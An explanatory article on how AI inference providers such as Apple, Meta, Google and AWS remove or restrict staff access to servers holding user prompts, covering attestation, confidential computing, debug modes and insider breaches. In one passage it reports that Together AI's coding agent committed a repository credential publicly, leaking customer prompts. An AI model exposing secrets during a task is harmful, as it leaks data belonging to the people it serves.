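# Removing privileged operator access from AI inference servers

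## What operator access is and why AI servers have it

An inference server is a machine that runs a trained AI model to answer requests. When someone asks a chatbot a question, an inference server in a data center computes the reply. Operators are the provider's employees or contractors, including system administrators and site reliability engineers, who keep the service running and fast. They have traditionally had privileged access, the ability to run commands on a production machine, read its memory, change its software or copy its data.

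Since 2024, several large companies have built AI services that deny their own staff privileged operator access. The first was Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles Apple Intelligence requests too demanding for a phone. Meta's Private Processing, Google's Private AI Compute and Mantle, the engine inside Amazon's Bedrock model service, came later and differ considerably in design. All four work without tools that engineers ordinarily rely on.

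### A slow server

If a model server that normally replies in two seconds starts taking thirty, the engineer on call first checks its metrics. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models, documents web addresses where monitoring tools can fetch the server's health, metrics and current load. These addresses return counts and timings but no prompt text. The engineer might see requests piling up while the graphics processors are idle, and could conclude that something is stuck, but not what.

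An engineer logs in to a server and opens a shell, a program for running arbitrary commands on a machine, usually remotely through an encrypted login protocol called SSH. With a shell, the engineer can list the running processes, read log files and restart the server. For a server that looks healthy but processes nothing, a thread on the vLLM forum, *No Received request after vllm v0.10.2*, recommends restarting it, checking whether it ran out of memory, confirming that the model finished loading, and switching on extra tracing to find where the process hangs. *SEC06-BP03 Reduce manual management and interactive access*, a guideline from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, lists other routine reasons for logging in, such as patches and configuration changes.

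At the next step, an engineer may see users' prompts. If one request is jamming the queue, perhaps because it contains a very long document, the quickest way to find it is to look at the requests. vLLM does not log requests by default. According to another forum thread, *Vllm 0.16.0 version log changes*, releases from 0.11.2 on log the prompt text only if someone turns on request logging and sets the log level to "debug". Those defaults guard against careless logging, but an engineer with privileged access can change both settings.

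If the logs don't help, the engineer can attach a debugger, a tool that pauses a running program and displays its memory. On a frozen model server, it would show which instruction each part of the program is waiting at and the queue of waiting requests, including the users' words. These might be a question about a diagnosis, a draft contract, or source code with a password left in. The engineer isn't snooping, but the prompts are the server's workload, so anyone who examines that workload closely will see them.

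### Why encryption in transit does not keep operators out

Connections to AI services normally use TLS, the protocol behind the padlock in a browser. TLS protects a message between the user's device and the provider's machine, which then decrypts it. A messaging service such as iMessage can keep messages private from the provider too, because its servers only pass them along. The sender encrypts each message for the recipient, and the company never holds the key.

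A model cannot process ordinary encrypted text, so the prompt has to be decrypted somewhere first. To produce a reply, the server splits the prompt into short pieces called tokens, looks up a list of numbers for each token and multiplies those numbers through the layers of the model. Well-encrypted text is indistinguishable from random bytes, so the model could not give a meaningful reply to it. Some schemes can compute on data that stays encrypted, but *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's 2024 description of its system, assumes that the model needs an unencrypted request and therefore rules out complete end-to-end encryption.

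A prompt may be readable well before it reaches the model. In many services, TLS encryption ends at a load balancer, a machine that spreads incoming requests over the servers behind it, and Apple worries that such a machine could log thousands of requests wholesale during a troubleshooting session. Attackers have also stolen prompts at this stage. For *Three breaches, endless leaks*, Moore (2026) planted web links and credentials in about two million prompts, watched for anyone using them, and found breaches at three inference providers. In the largest, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), some of the stolen credentials came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, which suggests that the requests were copied as they arrived. Some of the stolen requests across the three breaches carried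 a "Zero Data Retention" flag, which tells the provider not to store the prompt but cannot stop an intruder from reading incoming traffic.

### What there is to steal, and who ends up with it

An AI server holds two things worth stealing, user data and model weights. User data means the prompts, attached files and replies. Model weights are the numbers, fixed in training, that make up the model, and a person who copies them can run the model elsewhere without paying for the training. User data passes through continuously, so a thief has to be present at the right moment or find a stored copy, but the weights stay on every server that runs the model and need to be copied only once. The data and the weights may also have different owners. On Bedrock, the weights can belong to an outside developer and the prompts to an Amazon customer, while Amazon runs the server. AWS's December 2025 post *Exploring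 the zero operator access design of Mantle* describes hardware-signed checks on the services that handle user data or weights, while Apple wrote its requirements around user data.

Access can go wrong by accident, through a malicious insider, or through stolen administrator credentials.

Apple's example of an accident is an administrator who copies user data while backing up a live server during an outage. A real accident happened at Together AI, an inference provider, in 2026. The company had collected samples of customer prompts for testing, with authorization, and kept them in a private repository. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one of the company's AI coding agents then committed a credential for that repository to a public one, and that an outsider downloaded the samples. *Security event* (Together AI, 2026) dates the affected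 prompts to June and July. The outsider did not need access to an inference server, because the company had already made an approved copy of the prompts elsewhere.

A well-documented case of malicious insiders comes from Twitter. In 2019 US prosecutors charged two former employees, Ali Alzabarah and Ahmad Abouammo, with acting as illegal agents of Saudi Arabia. The complaint alleges that Saudi officials persuaded both men to use their employee credentials to look up the email addresses, phone numbers, IP addresses and birth dates of the government's critics, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged*. Alzabarah, a site reliability engineer, was accused of accessing more than 6,000 accounts, HuffPost reported. He left the country the day after Twitter's managers confronted him and has been charged but not convicted. A jury convicted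 Abouammo, who managed media partnerships, in 2022 after evidence of bribes that included a watch he valued at $42,000, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Twitter Employee Found Guilty of Acting as an Agent*. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held that prosecutors had brought one of the charges, over a falsified invoice, in the wrong place, as Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Sides With Convicted Saudi Spy in Venue Fight* (2026) reported.

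The Twitter case is an imperfect guide to AI servers, because the data was account information and the accusation does not depend on anyone having opened a shell. But Twitter's terms of employment already forbade what the two men did, and they did it anyway. Since then, some operators have used cruder methods to collect prompts. The Hacker News reported that sellers on one AI inference marketplace offered models at the lowest prices, turned on request logging and kept the requests they received. One of these sellers took passwords from two prompts and tried them by hand.

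An outsider who steals an operator's credentials gains the operator's access. Fireworks AI, another inference provider, found unauthorized use of its internal credentials on October 6, 2026. Uber was among the customers affected. According to Uber's account, relayed in David's *Fireworks AI Breach* (2026), the attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's license data in a cloud environment that Uber had built for Fireworks, without triggering Uber's alerts. The workplace-software company Notion had trouble finding out what the intruder had seen. According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), Fireworks reported on November 2 that a small set of data had been accessed, but that set turned out to hold only synthetic test material. Four days later, Fireworks warned that customer data might be involved. On November 8, more than a month after discovering the unauthorized use,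 it confirmed the final dataset, which contained transcripts of AI chats.

### Three degrees of restriction

The mildest restriction leaves operator access in place and governs its use through policy and audit. AWS's version is fairly demanding. Employees can reach only the systems a task requires, and only for as long as the task requires them. Credentials expire quickly, sensitive operations need more than one person's approval, and a central log ties every action to a named person. An alarm sounds if a machine's logging program stops.

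Systems that control operator access through policy and audit usually also allow break-glass access, which is emergency privileged access that is normally closed and is recorded when used. For example, an on-call engineer whose everyday account cannot reach production might enter a reason and receive an emergency role for an hour, while a manager is notified. Apple argues that even if the controls on such access are well designed, limits are exceptionally hard to enforce once the access is in active use. An audit log can show that someone copied a file, but only after the file has been taken. Supervised emergency access nevertheless remains the main alternative to the stricter designs.

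A stronger restriction leaves operators in control of the physical machine but makes the data they find there unreadable. It depends on confidential virtual machines. A virtual machine is a computer defined in software, and several can share one physical server. When it is confidential, the processor encrypts its memory and isolates it from the host, meaning the physical machine and the system software beneath the virtual machine. With Intel's version, TDX, a host administrator can shut the virtual machine down, but copying its memory yields only ciphertext. AI models do most of their work on graphics processors, so those need protection too. Google Cloud combines TDX with NVIDIA's equivalent to protect data all the way from the main processor to the graphics processor.

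Encrypted memory has two known weaknesses. The first is that someone who controls the host may still learn things from side channels, which are indirect traces such as timing or patterns of memory use. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* (June 2026) names these attacks as a reason not to rely on confidential computing alone. The second is that the processor must decrypt memory for programs running inside the protected machine, so malicious code running there can read it. In November 2026 an intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang, the model-serving program used by the provider NEAR AI, and became able to run code on one inference server. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that the intruder could have observed user requests being processed there, including those in confidential mode. An operator with a privileged shell inside the protected machine could observe requests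 in the same way.

The strictest arrangement therefore removes the means of access. AWS says its Nitro System, the hardware and software beneath its rented virtual machines, has no mechanism for anyone to log in to a host or read a customer's memory. Staff do maintenance through a limited set of audited commands, none of which can return customer data. AWS takes the same approach to inference with its Mantle engine, where it installs no SSH, remote session manager or serial console. All Bedrock models run on Mantle, according to AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock*. AWS acknowledges that when a subtle fault appears on a Nitro host, engineers cannot debug it in place and have to work with the customer to reproduce it on separate, non-production hardware.

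A company can restrict operator access to different degrees in different systems. AWS says that in certain services, including Nitro, its operators have no technical means of reaching customer data, and it describes least privilege and monitoring for access to other systems that hold such data. Even if the provider's operators cannot access the host, a customer's own administrators can still log in to the virtual machines the customer rents, unless the customer builds an image that prevents this. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* suggests that option for highly sensitive data.

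### A ban that holds during an outage

Apple's 2024 document sets five requirements for Private Cloud Compute. One of them, "no privileged runtime access", is the clearest statement of the strict position. The servers must have no privileged interface that would let Apple's reliability staff bypass the privacy guarantees, "even when working to resolve an outage or other severe incident". They must also have no way to expand privileges while the server runs, such as by loading additional software.

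An exception for emergencies would undo most of the rule, because engineers most want access during an outage, and an attacker with stolen credentials could wait for one or cause one. The clause about enlargement is needed because an operator could otherwise install a shell on a server that shipped without one. Apple's servers accept only code that Apple has signed and approved for that particular machine, and nobody can add to the approved set while the server is running. Apple kept all five requirements when it extended the service to Google's data centers in June 2026, and it applies the ban there to firmware and host software as well as its own programs. It also said that the full set of protections would arrive gradually over a summer preview.

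Still, this restriction applies only at runtime. Apple cannot add a shell to a running server, but it could write a new release that contains one, sign it and restart the machine. Attestation and a transparency log address this. Attestation is a hardware-signed statement of which software and settings a machine started with. It identifies the software by measurements, cryptographic digests that change if even one byte does, so a server restarted with an added shell would report a different measurement. A phone can learn which measurements to accept from the transparency log, an append-only public record of the releases that clients may trust. Before sending a request, an iPhone checks the server's software against Apple's log. If it detects inconsistencies in the log, the request stays on the phone and the user gets an alert, according to Apple's support pages.

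Apple could still release software with a shell, but it would have to enter the release in the log and publish it, and outside researchers could then analyze it. Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, proposed a four-level scale for cloud AI that treats this kind of checking as a separate step. Level 0 relies largely on policy. Level 1 adds closed, auditable inference environments with a measured startup. Level 2 adds verification by outsiders and measures against singling out particular users. Level 3 adds defenses against side channels and tampering in the hardware supply chain. A provider that removes every login tool from its servers but lets nobody outside inspect the software would not reach Level 2.

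## Choosing the boundary that staff may not cross

Removing SSH from a server closes the route engineers use most, but they usually have others. Someone who cannot log in may still ship a new version of the software, change a setting to log requests, or open the memory dump from a crashed program. A provider that wants to keep its staff out must first list every way a person could reach user data on a running machine, and who can use each one.

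For each path, the provider has four options. It can remove the path. It can blind it, leaving it open but ensuring that anyone who uses it finds only encrypted data. It can filter it, so that only information approved in advance gets through. Or it can split it, so that no person or company can use it alone. Removal is safest, but no provider can remove every path, because people still have to sign software releases and replace broken hardware.

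### Twelve ways in

Most of the examples in the table come from Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025), last revised in October 2026. Others come from NCC Group, a security consultancy that Google hired to review its system. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) summarizes that review, which took ten consultants 100 person-days.

| Path | Who usually holds it | What to do with it |
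|---|---|---|
| Login (SSH, remote session, serial console) | On-call engineers, administrators | Remove. AWS installs no login tools in Mantle. |
| Debugger | Developers of the serving program | Remove. In Meta's system, the graphics processor also locks its hardware debugging port. |
| New code on a running server | Release engineers | Remove. Meta loads the application once, at startup, and must reset the virtual machine to change it. |
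| Configuration | Service owners | Filter and split. Google told Anderson and colleagues that code review could detect a change that disables log redaction. |
| Logs and metrics | Service owners, monitoring teams | Filter. Meta exports only those text log messages that match an approved pattern. |
| Crash dumps | Developers | Remove or filter. |
| Host | Data-center administrators | Blind, as Meta does, or remove access as well, as Apple requires in Google's data centers. |
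| Management controller | Hardware operations staff | Filter, so that it can restart a machine but cannot read memory or load unapproved firmware. |
| Firmware | Hardware makers, firmware engineers | Split. The maker signs it, and Meta's app rejects servers whose firmware is too old. |
| Physical access | Technicians, suppliers | Blind by encrypting memory, and split by controlling who handles the hardware. |
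| Release signing | Release engineers | Split. Meta requires review by several people and a signature from an outside company, Cloudflare. |
| Fleet scheduler | Platform engineers | Blind. Meta's load balancer chooses a machine without knowing who the user is. |

The paths depend on one another. Anyone who can sign a release without a second person can restore shell access, so the controls on signing have to be at least as strong as the ban on logging in.

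The fleet scheduler is easily overlooked software that decides which machines run which job and, together with the load balancer, where each request goes. Someone who controlled it could compromise one machine and steer a chosen person's requests to it, without breaking into every server. Meta therefore sends the opening connection through a relay run by another company, which hides the user's internet address while Meta's systems pick a server. In some features, later traffic travels directly and may reveal the address. Meta then relies on random selection, a minimum number of candidate machines and strict limits on retries.

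A provider can also set the boundary by time, giving staff more freedom before any user data arrives. Google applies one set of access rules to its machines while the service loads, when repairs are permitted, and a stricter set while the service runs. According to Google's documentation, a machine in the repair state needs a fresh installation and cannot reach data from the running service. Anderson and colleagues found the rules appropriate as written but did not examine how Google implements them. At Meta, a new virtual machine can export logs without restriction until it generates the key that clients will use to connect, and it cannot return to the unrestricted state after that.

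Some data leaves the protected machine for the user's benefit. If someone asks Meta's assistant for a sports score, the model inside the machine writes a search query and sends it, unencrypted, to Meta's ordinary infrastructure, which forwards it to a search engine. Meta limits each query to 100 characters and each prompt to five queries, does not link queries to the user's identity, and shows the user exactly what was sent. Users can also turn web search off. When it is on, up to 500 characters per prompt can still cross the boundary. Their content depends on the model and its instructions, both of which Meta keeps private even from the researchers who inspect its code.

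### What each architecture asks users to trust

Apple's original servers run a sealed operating system on dedicated hardware. Apple designs the processor, writes the operating system and runs the machines, and there is no separate host beneath the system for another administrator to control. Gruber (2024) quotes Apple's statement that the servers cannot enable Developer Mode and lack the tools needed for debugging. The data is safe as long as there is no way into any part of the machine, from chip to application. Apple's bounty program, described in *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, covers break-ins through physical access or internal interfaces, so Apple does not assume that it has closed every way in.

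Google takes a similar approach for the machines that run its Gemini models. These machines use Google's own AI chips (TPUs) on what Google calls a hardened platform. *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) states that they allow no shell access, and no human access to user data even in break-glass emergencies. Google describes the platform's protections as comparable to those of confidential computing.

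Before a request reaches a TPU, it passes through Google's front-end servers, which are confidential virtual machines on AMD processors. Meta uses the same AMD technology for its whole service, together with NVIDIA graphics processors that have matching protections. Here the untrusted host starts the virtual machine, supplies its files and carries its network traffic, but the virtual machine checks each software package against a published digest before loading it.

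Meta lists SSH logins among the events it monitors on the host, so its administrators can apparently still log in, but they should find only encrypted memory there. Under AMD's design, the main attack left to a malicious host is denying service by shutting down the virtual machine or starving it of resources. Users have to trust AMD, NVIDIA and all the software inside the virtual machine.

Meta acknowledges that the memory on its NVIDIA H100 processors is not encrypted, and neither are the links between them. It argues that the links are hard to tap because they are so fast and nobody sells equipment for doing it. This is a reasonable defense against a technician with brief access to the data center, but a weaker one against an attacker with the engineering staff to build that equipment.

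Amazon runs its Mantle service itself, with no login path for staff, a design AWS calls "zero operator access". AWS says staff instead administer the system through automation and secure programming interfaces that protect customer data. Every update to the inference software must be signed, and AWS verifies the signature before deployment. The services that handle model weights and prompts also produce signed measurements through NitroTPM, a security component that records what a machine started with. Model developers have no access either, because inference runs in an Amazon account they cannot enter.

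The strength of this protection depends on what the administrative interfaces can do. A command that restarts a server exposes nothing, but one that returns a bundle of diagnostic files might. AWS's post about Mantle does not list the commands or describe a step in which the customer's own software checks the signed measurements before sending a prompt. The customer makes a TLS connection to an Amazon address and trusts AWS to have put the right machine behind it.

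Bedrock may also keep data after Mantle has finished with it. AWS's *Inference endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* explains that the Responses API, one of Bedrock's interfaces, stores responses by default so that a conversation can continue later. One model on Bedrock, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, came with mandatory 30-day retention, according to InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time*. Preventing anyone from logging in to a server does not protect copies stored elsewhere, so a customer needs to ask separately who can read them.

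### Why Apple put the host back inside the boundary

Apple's expansion to Google Cloud, announced in June 2026, uses confidential virtual machines and bans access to the machines they run on. The Google servers handle Apple's most demanding requests, such as those in which a model uses several tools in turn. According to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026), Intel's TDX protects the virtual machines, NVIDIA's Blackwell processors run the models under equivalent protection, and Google's Titan chip is the root of trust for checking what each machine started with. Apple continues to run its own servers alongside Google's.

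The usual reason to use confidential computing is that it shrinks the trusted computing base. If the processor hides the data from the host, a flaw in the host's software or a dishonest host administrator matters much less. Apple gives up that advantage by including the firmware, host, guest operating system and application in the trusted computing base, and it forbids privileged access to all of them.

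Apple's reason is the risk of side-channel attacks, which can work without decrypting any memory. The host decides when the virtual machine runs, and the two share parts of the processor. In one well-known class of attack, the attacker monitors the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data. As the protected program runs, it pushes other data out of the cache, and the attacker can infer from the pattern which areas of memory the program used. That pattern can sometimes reveal secrets. AMD does not include these attacks in the scope of the protection that Meta uses, and leaves software developers to defend against them.

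Such an attack generally requires running code on the host, so an insider cannot begin one if no operator can do that. Encryption helps if the ban fails, for instance because an intruder finds a flaw in the host software. The drawback is that Apple has more software to get right and publish. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla write that the two companies built an open-source set of host programs so that outsiders could inspect them. Google presumably also loses some of its usual maintenance tools on these machines. Apple adds two hardware checks, an append-only ledger of the machines and attestation rooted in chips from at least two vendors.

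Apple also divides the software inside the boundary. A dedicated, isolated process reads the incoming network data for each request, which should contain any maliciously malformed request. The shared inference software restarts frequently, which limits how long an intruder could stay. The keys that prove a server's identity sit in a separate confidential virtual machine that accepts no outside input. An intruder who exploited the model-serving program, as happened at NEAR AI, might still see requests passing through at the time, but should not be able to take the keys and impersonate a genuine server.

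### No announced end to the rollout

In June, Apple announced that it would phase in the protections over a summer preview, and MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) described the Google Cloud system as "not fully implemented". *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google Cloud* (Christoffel, 2026) reported that by July 6 Apple was already using Google's servers for features in some iOS 26 apps, with a pop-up asking for permission. Some real requests may therefore have run on these machines before every protection was in place.

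The preview ended when Apple released iOS 27 on September 14. *Here's every security fix included in iOS 27 and iPadOS 27* (Mendes, 2026) covered the release's security notes that day. Apple does not appear to have announced that the protections are complete. An Apple privacy notice dated September 14 describes Private Cloud Compute without mentioning Google. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to company documents, recorded a revised list of topics for Apple's security guide that includes none about Google Cloud. The latest audit Apple lists for server provisioning covers a period ending April 30, before the expansion.

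For now, the June announcement is evidence of what Apple designed, but it doesn't establish that every server in Google's data centers already works that way. Apple may have finished the work without saying so.

### A lone insider and a whole company

NCC Group's review of Google's system states the limits of these designs most clearly. Anderson and colleagues write that Google aims to stop a rogue administrator from obtaining user data, even by abusing control of the host on any number of internal servers. They judged that users would be well protected from malicious insiders, but that Google could still expose the data if it decided to do so "as a whole organization".

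The weakness is in how a phone establishes trust in a server. The phone holds a public key, and a Google service called Keystore holds the matching private key. Keystore will decrypt messages for a front-end server only if that server presents a token from Borg Prime, the system that assigns jobs across Google's network. Borg Prime is supposed to issue the token only after checking the server's attestation. If Google made Borg Prime issue a token to an altered server, Keystore would accept it, and the server could copy users' data to an outside system. Only the relays that hide users' internet addresses would still protect them, by making it harder to pick out one person.

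Data could escape through any one of Borg Prime, Keystore or the TPU hardware. Google runs each under procedures meant to stop a single insider from subverting it. But several insiders could also act together. Two colleagues might collude, or an executive might give an order to a small team. Google says its protections apply to "any single or coordinated insider access", but the reviewers, Anderson and colleagues, vouch for the procedures only against a single inside attacker and do not estimate how many people it would take to defeat them.

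They consider Google's residual power unavoidable. The chip that runs the model has to work on readable data, so whoever designs the chip could add a hidden way to copy that data out. Two kinds of cryptography could in theory prevent this. Fully homomorphic encryption would let the chip compute on data it cannot read. Multi-party computation would divide the work among several companies, so that all or nearly all of them would have to collude to see the prompt. Both can handle small tasks such as producing a digital signature, but running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation.

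That argument applies to any company that designs its own chips. The other systems differ from Google's in how many of the important roles one company holds.

| System | Makes the hardware that signs attestations | Runs the machines | Approves the software | Checks a server before sending it data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's own servers | Apple | Apple | Apple | User's device, against Apple's public log |
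| Google Private AI Compute | Google, AMD | Google | Google | Google's internal systems; the device checks for a key they control |
| Meta Private Processing | AMD, NVIDIA | Meta | Meta | User's device, against a log signed by Cloudflare |
| AWS Mantle | AWS | AWS | AWS | AWS |
| Apple on Google Cloud | Intel, NVIDIA, Google | Google | Apple | User's device, which accepts only software Apple has approved |

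Apple holds every role on its own servers and also makes the phone that checks them. As an organization, it could build a flaw into a chip or change what the phone accepts. But it cannot easily run altered server software in secret, because an iPhone will refuse a server whose software is missing from the public log. Google also publishes digests of its server software, but *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper proposing an open alternative, argues that Google's assurances are hard to verify because the code is closed and there are no binaries to inspect.

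Meta does not make the processors that sign its attestations, so it cannot simply forge them. It considers dishonest insiders and dishonest suppliers separately, and treats collusion between the company and its hardware vendors as out of scope. But Meta could change WhatsApp, which contains the list of trusted keys. Meta also owns the data centers and employs the guards, so the guards and locked cages that stop a lone technician from tampering with a server would not stop Meta itself. The unencrypted graphics memory is therefore a greater risk if Meta is the attacker.

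NCC Group's limit applies most clearly to AWS. Amazon designs the Nitro hardware, approves the software and checks the attestations, so if it chose to deploy a version of Mantle that copied prompts, no outside party would have to agree and no customer's software would reject it. AWS's claim is only about operators, so this does not contradict it. If Mantle works as described, it gives a bank substantial protection against a rogue Amazon engineer, but the bank has to rely on contracts and law for protection against Amazon itself.

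Apple's system on Google Cloud comes closest to splitting control between organizations. Google has the machines but cannot approve software for them, while Apple can approve software but has promised to publish every release. If the full set of protections is in place, then to gain access without the other's help, Google would have to defeat the hardware protections of machines in its own buildings, and Apple would have to leave public evidence or alter its phones.

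A government could try to compel either company. InfoQ quotes Jonathan Sandhu, a defense and enterprise systems architect, who asks what happens if Google has to comply with a government request that Apple would not have faced. An order to hand over data would yield little if Google cannot read it. An order to either company to help break the protections would be more serious, because Google has physical possession of the servers and Apple signs the software.

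## Building a server image without a shell or debugger

An inference server starts from an image, a complete set of files that includes the operating system, drivers, serving program and settings. Engineers build this image and copy it to every server in the fleet, so most of a server's behavior is set before it receives its first request. To keep staff out of the running machine, engineers have to leave the usual tools, such as shells and debuggers, out of the image and make sure nobody can add them later.

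### Taking out the tools

An ordinary Linux server comes with a shell, an SSH service, file-copying utilities and a package manager that can install a debugger. Apple built its server operating system from a hardened subset of iOS and macOS, leaving out remote shells and the tools administrators use to inspect a running system. It replaced them with tools that can report only a small, fixed set of operational metrics.

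Meta started with CentOS, a general-purpose version of Linux, and removed every service it considered non-essential. The base image contains the Linux kernel, a program that produces attestations, a bridge for network traffic and some metric collection. The serving program and the files it needs arrive separately in an isolated package called a container. Meta says SSH and console access to these virtual machines is "disabled" in production.

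Leaving a tool out of the image is safer than disabling it. A disabled program may still be on the disk, where a changed setting or a bug could start it, or an intruder who has taken over another program could run it directly. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports on a review that the security firm Trail of Bits carried out before Meta's launch. The reviewed image ran startup scripts written for Bash, the standard Linux shell. A shell that only runs startup scripts does not let anyone log in, but an intruder who was already inside could have used it.

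Leaving a tool out of the image achieves little if an engineer can copy it onto the server later, so the image also needs a rule about which programs may run.

A shell would still be unsafe under that rule. Apple notes that its code-signing system would stop a remote shell from loading additional software, but Apple left the shell out anyway because open-ended access gives an attacker so many options. Someone with a shell can combine approved programs in ways their developers never planned, for example by using one to read a file and another to send it elsewhere.

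### Deciding what may run

Apple enforces its rule with a trust cache, a list of cryptographic digests of the programs allowed to run. The operating system will not start a program whose digest is not on the list. The Secure Enclave, a separate security processor on Apple's chips, loads the signed list and keeps it fixed while the server runs.

The list must ship with the software it describes, so Apple packages both in a sealed archive called a cryptex. According to The Eclectic Light Company's *Which cryptexes does macOS Tahoe load?* (2026), cryptexes first appeared on the customized iPhones that Apple gives to security researchers. Each one supplied a trust cache and a disk image with the matching files. Apple's AI servers install cryptexes during startup, before normal operation begins.

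Checking programs as they start leaves a gap, because a program can generate new machine instructions while it runs. Web browsers routinely do this to speed up JavaScript, through a technique called just-in-time compilation. The browser writes instructions into memory and then has the processor execute them. Those instructions were never in a file, so no digest on the list covers them, and an intruder who controlled an approved program could use the same mechanism to run any code. Apple's servers do not let programs execute instructions they have written into memory.

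The ban is awkward for AI because popular model-serving software often compiles routines for the graphics processor while running. Apple wrote its own machine-learning software, with the control layers in Swift, a language that developers normally compile in advance. Meta uses vLLM and does not describe an equivalent ban, but it lists a "runtime kernel cache" among the items that need an entry in its transparency log. The cache presumably contains graphics routines that Meta compiled beforehand, which would at least reduce the need to compile them on a live server.

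Much of vLLM is written in Python. A Python program is a text file that another program, the interpreter, runs. Approving the interpreter does not restrict which scripts it can run, so the builder also has to protect the script files.

Apple gives all its code and model files the same protection as the system disk of a Mac, which is read-only and fails a cryptographic check if anyone alters it. Meta's startup code checks a digest of the main file system before using it. Apple provides a separate writable volume for temporary files. The Secure Enclave encrypts that volume with a random key and discards the key at every reboot, which makes any remaining files unreadable.

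Model files can contain code too. Before launch, Meta loaded its models from pickle files, a Python format that can include code that runs when a program opens the file. Hess and colleagues warned that a Meta engineer could hide code in such a file to copy user data out. Public inspection would not have caught it, because Meta shows its model files only to reviewers bound by confidentiality agreements. Meta has since moved to vLLM and the safetensors format, which stores the model's weights without executable code.

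One related weakness was still open when the review ended in August 2025. Meta's digest for a private set of files covered their contents but not their names, so an insider could have made the server use one file in place of another without changing the digest. Hess and colleagues rated the problem low severity. Meta replied that these files cannot contain code that the server would execute, which is reasonable now that the pickle files are gone.

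### Closing the connections to the host

Meta's confidential virtual machine has no network interface. Its traffic goes through a few controlled paths over VSOCK, a direct channel between a virtual machine and its host. An intruder who took over the serving program therefore could not open an ordinary internet connection. The container also separates the serving program from the rest of the virtual machine.

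The virtual machine needs some files from the host, and Meta provides two channels for them. One is open only during startup, and Meta closes it before the first user's request arrives. It carries files that stay the same for the life of the machine, such as the proof that its software appears in the public log. The other channel stays open for files that need refreshing, such as the list of software versions that Meta has withdrawn. Software inside the virtual machine checks each file before copying it into protected memory.

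The host also simulates the hardware an operating system expects, such as a clock, a disk controller and perhaps a keyboard. Drivers inside the virtual machine process whatever these simulated devices send, so a malicious host could send malformed data to try to trigger a driver bug. Each unnecessary device adds another driver that the host could attack.

Hess and colleagues found that Meta's virtual machine exposed input and output ports for devices that an inference server does not need, including a keyboard. They rated this medium severity, and Meta fixed it. They also found an available driver for a type of network switch that the virtual machine had no apparent reason to use. They recommended a short list of permitted devices, like one that Intel's engineers had developed for TDX. Meta's current design limits the additional kernel modules to graphics drivers.

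Google's system uses access-control lists to restrict the data it can send out through calls to other internal services. Anderson and colleagues included these lists in their review. The lists leave the network connection in place, so this protection depends on correct rules, unlike the protection from removing the network card.

### Measuring the image as it starts

However carefully a company builds an image, users benefit only if a server can prove that it started from that image. Meta's servers do so in stages:

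1. AMD's security processor computes a digest of the firmware, the kernel, the kernel's startup options and a small temporary file system.
2. The temporary file system contains the expected digest of the main file system and checks it before continuing.
3. If the machine uses a graphics processor, software in the virtual machine compares that processor's signed report with reference values from NVIDIA. The virtual machine shuts down if they do not match.
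4. A program in the main file system checks the application container and the proof of its entry in the public log, and adds both to the attestation.

If an insider adds a shell to the main file system, the second-stage check will fail. If the insider also alters the temporary file system to accept the change, the first-stage digest will differ, and the user's app will not find it in the public log.

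Meta allows the application container to load only once to prevent a time-of-check to time-of-use attack, in which an attacker changes something after a program checks it but before the program uses it. If staff could swap the container after the check, the attestation would describe software that was no longer running. Apple gets a similar guarantee from its trust cache, which lists the only code that can run on the server. An attestation that covers this list therefore covers all of that code.

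The third stage was missing when Trail of Bits first reviewed the system. The servers that ran Meta's models on graphics processors did not verify the processors' attestations, which Hess and colleagues rated a high-severity flaw. Meta added the check before launch.

### Debug switches in the hardware

Developers sometimes need to debug software inside a confidential virtual machine, so processor makers provide a setting that allows it. On AMD's processors, the host can start a virtual machine with debugging permitted and then have the security processor decrypt the virtual machine's memory. An administrator on the host could then read prompts even if the virtual machine contains no shell or debugger.

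Turning on debug mode does not change the software, so a virtual machine in debug mode can start from the published image and produce the published digest. An app that compared only digests would accept it. The app also has to check the debug setting, which each manufacturer reports differently.

| Technology | What debug mode permits | How a client can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| AMD SEV-SNP | The host can have the virtual machine's memory decrypted | A debug bit in the policy section of the signed report |
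| Intel TDX | The host can read and change the virtual machine's memory and processor state | A debug bit among the attributes in the signed report |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | The machine that started the enclave can read its console output | The software measurements are all zeros |
| NVIDIA confidential GPUs | Profiling tools work, with the normal protections off | A debug-status entry in the attestation result |

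The client has to refuse the connection rather than warn the user after sending the prompt, because by then the host could already have copied it. Hess and colleagues confirmed that WhatsApp refuses an AMD virtual machine unless its debug bit is zero. The app also rejects any virtual machine whose policy allows a migration agent, a helper that can move a running virtual machine to other hardware.

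AWS's design for Nitro Enclaves, a product for isolating sensitive code inside a rented server, is harder to misuse than AMD's or Intel's. With AMD or Intel, a developer who forgets to check the debug bit will accept a machine that the host can read. A Nitro enclave in debug mode has no genuine software measurement, so any client that checks for one will reject it. Mantle's attestations come from a different component, NitroTPM, so Amazon may handle debugging differently there.

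A phone may never receive the report from an NVIDIA graphics processor. In Meta's system, the virtual machine checks the report, and the phone relies on that check because the code that performs it is part of the published image. In normal confidential mode, the graphics processor locks its debugging port. It also locks its performance counters, because detailed counts of its activity could reveal something about the data. Developer mode unlocks the counters.

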